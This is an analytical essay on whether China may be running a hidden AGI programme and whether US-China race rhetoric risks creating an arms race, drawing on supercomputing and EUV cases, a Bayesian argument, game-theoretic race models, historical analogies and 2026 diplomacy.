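Published papers can also reveal that a supercomputer exists. By 2021 China had built at least two exascale supercomputers (machines that exceed one exaflops at 64-bit precision), but their operators entered neither in the TOP500. That October, the press reported that one of them, a new Sunway machine, had passed this speed in a test in March. In November a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, for simulating a quantum computer on the new Sunway. In 2022 another team described using more than 37 million of the machine's processor cores to train AI models with trillions of parameters.

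The Sunway machine therefore stayed out of the news for about seven months after that test. Its operators have never submitted an official speed for the ranking, and outsiders don't know everything it has run. The case suggests that outsiders will tend to learn about computers at state laboratories that let their scientists publish, because scientists want credit and have to explain what computer they used. It is less reassuring about a project whose staff are not allowed to publish.

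### The secret chipmaking project

People who think Beijing could hide an AGI programme can best support their view with its secret project to build extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only ASML sells these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. Reuters revealed in *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, where the machine filled almost an entire factory floor.

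The team finished the prototype in early 2025, and Reuters reported it that December. Ground News' summary of the Reuters report, *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, says the wider effort had lasted six years and came under Ding Xuexiang's Central Science and Technology Commission. Asia Times adds that Huawei was coordinating companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Reuters' sources compared the project to the Manhattan Project.

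The Chinese state can therefore organise thousands of people around a single technical goal and keep the most important work out of the press for years. The commission in charge would probably also run an AGI programme. It does not publish its plans, so nobody could have learned of the prototype from them. This is a strong argument against the view that a project of this size would quickly become public.

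The secret still came out before the prototype had made any working chips. When Reuters described the prototype, Beijing's target for working chips was 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. In mid-2026 Reuters still described it as years from production. An AGI programme might also be harder to hide, because it would need a six-figure number of scarce chips and the electricity to run them, while a lithography prototype fits in one building.

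People who know about a project may talk even when it leaves no documents. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of roughly one gigawatt that may not begin partial operations until late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek is a secretive company, but unnamed sources revealed the plan in the summer of 2026, more than a year before the site was due to open.

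The four historical cases are a biased sample because they all involve secrets that came out, and nobody can list the projects that stayed secret. The cases can show how secrets emerge and roughly how long that takes, but not what fraction of secrets survive.

### What a hidden model would reveal

A finished model leaves the least physical evidence. Its parameters can fit on a few storage drives, and outsiders can't test a model that its developer never releases. A Chinese state project could keep its best model private, as Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes do, so the gap between public American and Chinese models doesn't prove that China has nothing better.

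A secret state programme might show up in the models that companies release. If Beijing took chips and researchers from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for it, their public models would probably fall further behind American ones. The gap widened on some measures in autumn 2026, but the new obstacles to renting chips and distilling American models could explain that on their own. The evidence for a secret programme would be stronger if the companies' research slowed while China's chip supply was growing.

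### How much the silence should count

The rule for updating on silence is:

odds after = odds before × P(no trace if a programme exists) / P(no trace if none exists)

Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent probability that Beijing has an AGI programme. They think a programme would have a 30 per cent chance of leaving no public trace. Without a programme, they put the chance of seeing no trace at 95 per cent, because observers occasionally mistake something ordinary for evidence. Their starting odds, the probability that a programme exists divided by the probability that it doesn't, are 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111. If no trace is seen, the odds fall to 0.111 × 0.3 / 0.95, or 0.035, which is a probability of about 3 per cent.

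The answer changes a great deal if a programme is easy to hide. The table keeps the 0.95 fixed and varies the other two numbers. All the values are illustrative.

| Chance that a programme leaves no trace | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 12% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 27% | 46% |
| 1 | 10% | 31% | 51% |

In the last row, Beijing can hide a programme perfectly, so the lack of evidence makes almost no difference to the estimate. Webster's argument can show, at most, that this lack of evidence doesn't count against a programme. It can't show that a programme is likely, so someone who starts at 50 per cent and stays there needs another reason for that figure.

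Which row applies depends on the type of programme. A new site with 100,000 or more accelerators would probably be visible from space, and it would take chips from companies that badly want them. Its purpose might remain secret for a while, but 0.3 seems a reasonable guess for a project of that size after a few years. For a group using 1,000 accelerators, 0.8 may be too low. Such a group could not use current methods to train a model that competes with the best American ones, but it might matter if Zhu Songchun is right that AGI needs much less data.

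The chances of missing each trace are not independent, so they should not simply be multiplied. If satellites, chip records, documents and human sources each had an even chance of revealing a programme, and those chances were independent, the chance of missing it completely would be about 6 per cent. But a government that took secrecy seriously would guard against all four at once, and foreign researchers' limited view of China weakens several of them together, so the real chance of missing it could be several times higher.

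The longer a programme has run, the more likely it is to have been exposed. If a programme had a one-in-five chance of coming to light in any year, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of staying secret for six months and about a 50 per cent chance of staying secret for three years. The lack of any disclosure is therefore moderate evidence against a large programme that began in 2023, soon after ChatGPT, but almost no evidence about a decision that Beijing might have taken since *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion in November 2026.

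## Whether talk of a race brings one about

A government that isn't racing today might start because it believes its rival already is. Many critics of the claim that China is racing therefore make a second argument, which doesn't depend on what Beijing currently wants. If American officials are wrong about China, acting on their belief could make it true, and even if they are right, racing could leave both countries worse off.

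### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened. The second state responds in kind, the first takes this as proof of hostile intent, and both end up less safe even though neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, since a data centre that serves factories can look just like one built for AGI. It may also meet the first, if the leader in AI research could become impossible to catch.

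American chip controls are the clearest example so far. Transformer cites Axios reporters who found that President Biden's senior officials calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. The officials thought they were protecting an American lead, but Xi Jinping saw a foreign "chokehold" and called for extraordinary measures to end it. China had been investing heavily in chipmaking since 2014, and the controls made that effort more urgent. Nobody has shown a similar Chinese response in AGI.

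### A model with two teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known mathematical model of an AI race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The faster team builds the first AGI, and its safety level is also the probability that the AGI is safe. If the AGI is unsafe, both teams get nothing. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", meaning how much each team minds the other winning.

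Suppose the leader has a capability of 1 and the follower 0.8. If *e* is 1, each team thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster, so the follower will drop all its precautions if that would let it win. Without precautions, the follower's speed would be 0.8. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80 per cent.

If *e* is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. The follower could match its speed only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20 per cent chance of winning the full prize. If it loses, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so it has no reason to cut corners. The chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. Talk of a race could make AGI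 more dangerous by making each country more afraid of the other's victory, even if it doesn't change what either can do.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and *e* is 1. If neither team knows either number, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both numbers are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so teams that are almost level take almost no precautions. The average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. Making the numbers public reduces the danger only when the lead is more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

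The model leaves out agreements between the teams. Governments rarely accept limits unless they can check on each other, so information could also make a race easier to stop.

### The argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a country's own interests. They begin with four assumptions behind the case for it:

- AGI is feasible soon.
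- Whoever controls AGI will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every rival.
- A country's security depends heavily on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is racing, or probably will.

They accept all four at first and ask what follows if racing is also dangerous. The table shows how the value they assign to each outcome for a country changes as their argument proceeds.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
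|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

The second row reflects several dangers, including AGI that escapes human control, misuse by the people who control it, and a preventive war by a country afraid of losing. Better technical methods for making AI do what its developers intend would deal with only the first. The others need laws and agreements, which take time. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because a test achieves little if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have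 half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

In the third row, winning is worth less. A country with slightly weaker AI might still be able to defend itself, so the winner might need a very long lead. The loser could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres before the lead grew that long. An intelligence explosion might produce a long lead quickly, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make it harder for any government to control the result.

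They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at this point. But by their numbers, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a country that even slightly suspects its rival of racing should still race. Their conclusion therefore depends on the last row, where cooperation makes mutual restraint much more valuable. They say that assessing the likelihood of sufficient cooperation is outside the scope of their paper.

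They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes. Taken literally, though, the last row gives a threshold for holding back. If *p* is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 5 × (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3 × (1 − *p*) + *p*, so holding back is better as long as *p* is below two-thirds. If the country's decision to race would make its rival certain to race too, racing is worth only 1, and the threshold rises to 80 per cent. So the argument against racing is stronger if talk of a race is self-fulfilling, but it doesn't depend on that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no country is in that situation.

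Rendall and colleagues develop the argument in their October 2026 paper. Two of the three also wrote the earlier paper, so the two papers don't independently support each other. Rendall and colleagues identify three risks for the United States: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI.

The first needs little argument, since at most one country can win. The second depends on fear. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength in a crisis or panic about a sudden shift in power. Rendall and colleagues admit it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over data centres that seem harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. This route to war is plausible but speculative.

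They consider the third risk the worst because it would harm the winner of the race too. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Researchers' opinions can't establish that the danger is real, but a government doesn't need to be sure that it is to want more time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from this risk. He argued that a country could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety, but would have no such room in a close race. The Armstrong model supports this argument. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then persuade or force Beijing to accept its rules. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

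### Whether restraint hands over the lead

Supporters of racing answer that if one side holds back, the other takes the lead. *Nathan Goes to China*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, calls this the "but China" endpoint because so many American arguments about AI policy end there. The strength of this answer depends on how much a side would lose by holding back.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect the race too little to matter, and might even help the United States. That is believable for testing and reporting rules. In the Armstrong model, too, precautions put hardly any pressure on the leader if they slow it only slightly compared with the gap between the teams. But a real slowdown could erase the US lead. If the United States is six and a half months ahead and slows to half speed while China does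 not, China will catch up in 13 months.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry and seek global cooperation. He argued that America can slow down only if China is slowed too. In the example above, if something also held China to three-quarters of its normal speed, the American lead would last 26 months.

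The arithmetic may understate how much restraint by one side would help, because it is based on the assumption that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from American models, slower American progress would slow them too.

Amodei's position also contains a tension, because tighter chip controls might give Washington time to make AI safer but make an agreement with China harder to reach. Such controls are one way to slow China without its consent, and Beijing treats them as an attempt to hold it down. An agreed slowdown would avoid this problem, but each side would need to verify that the other was complying.

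### What visitors heard in China

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China in 2024 and wrote up his conversations as *Why a US AI "Manhattan Project" could backfire*. He found plenty of technical skill but little money or political will behind a push for AGI. Most people he asked said they didn't know what might change that. One suggestion was that a prominent, state-led American project would change it fastest, especially if its explicit goal was American dominance. The programme the USCC proposed that November closely fits this description.

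This is weaker evidence than a claim that Chinese officials have said how they would respond. It was one suggestion, a guess about a hypothetical event, and many of the people Todd asked had no answer. Todd did not name his sources, and anyone in China who wanted to discourage an American project would have had a reason to say the same thing. The conversations also took place before DeepSeek's R1 and *Qiushi*'s article on an intelligence explosion, so Beijing may need less prompting now. The suggestion is believable mainly because it makes sense. China's government announced its first national AI plan two months after AlphaGo's victory, and an American state project aimed at dominating China would be much harder to ignore than a Go match.

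Other visitors' reports have similar limits. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who spent two weeks in China in 2026, doesn't name the people or institutions he heard from. He also warns that most of the people he met spoke English, which makes them unusual. Steve Hsu, an American physicist, came back from Beijing in 2024 with a different emphasis from Todd's. The scientists and investors he met were quietly confident that the United States could not stop China's rise, in AI or anything else. According to *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, a popular retelling of Hsu's account was a "somewhat lossy reflection" of what he had said. Such reports are a reasonable guide to the mood among Chinese technologists, but they are weak evidence of what the Politburo would do.

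### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project is the obvious case of a race that began with fear of a rival. German scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German army started a uranium project the next year. By mid-1942 the army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the work remained small. General Groves took over the American project that September.

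In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards because the project had lost its purpose for him, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used the weapon against Japan in August.

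*Winning arms races* describes the German threat by that stage as "an outright propaganda lie", and argues that the project's leaders should have asked what would happen after they won. That description is too harsh, because few people had seen the evidence and the war with Japan supplied another reason to continue. But the case shows that a large programme can continue after the fear that started it has gone. The Manhattan Project had no formal checkpoints and no board with legal authority over key decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends both for any American state project on AGI, with the board's authority covering decisions such as whether to train a new model.

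The comparison cannot show whether talk of a race provokes a rival, because the American project was secret and so could not have pushed Germany into racing. The Soviet response is more relevant. Stalin's spies had told him about the Manhattan Project years earlier, and he had approved a modest programme, but he made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima showed that it worked. Aschenbrenner expects something similar with AGI. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he writes that Washington took the bomb seriously once most scientists thought it possible, and he predicts that evidence of rapid AI progress will have the same effect. If governments behave this way, American companies' progress could set off a Chinese programme without any action by politicians.

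AGI may also be unlike the atomic bomb. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* suggests that AGI could be "intelligence on tap", which thousands of companies would combine with other tools to make different products. There might then be no single secret for a state project to protect.

### The missile gap

The missile gap is a better test of what false beliefs about a rival can do. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared it was far ahead in long-range missiles. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

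American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union that August. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, less than a hundredth of the 500 that had been forecast, and the United States was well ahead.

Better information ended the scare, but the build-up continued, and within ten years a race that had existed mainly in American forecasts became real. Kennedy's administration ordered about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles of all types. The Soviet Union then built its own large force and passed that number around the end of the decade. The missile gap was not the only cause, since the Cuban missile crisis had also shown Moscow how far behind it was.

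In the Armstrong model, a leader that discovers it has a large lead has room to be more careful. Kennedy's government discovered such a lead in missiles and kept building them, which is a reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's expectation that Washington would use an AI lead to make time for safety.

During the missile gap, Americans wrongly believed that the United States was behind, whereas most estimates today put it ahead of China in both AI chips and models. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged that mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, but Beijing usually plays down its AI ambitions. And a count of Chinese accelerators, unlike a count of missiles, would not show what Beijing intends to use them for.

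### The talks of 2026

If the security dilemma is the problem, direct talks are one way to reduce it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sent a group to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 and reported in *Ahead of Beijing* that there was a basis for structured dialogue on AI risks. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

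The September summit produced the dialogue on AI and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. Two days before the summit, Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI".

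Trump was just as firm afterwards, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead of at least a year, longer than most measurements suggest, and gave it as a reason not to open American AI to China. He wanted to keep the lead and did not propose giving up any of it for safety.

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports a television interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. He said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This goes further than Biden and Xi's statement of November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese accounts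 were more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no specific military commitment. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says the Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

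A promise about autonomous weapons could make a crisis less dangerous, but it wouldn't slow the development of AGI. Neither leader announced a limit on training or computing power. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Three days before the meeting, the US government had issued its rule on renting chips remotely, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.
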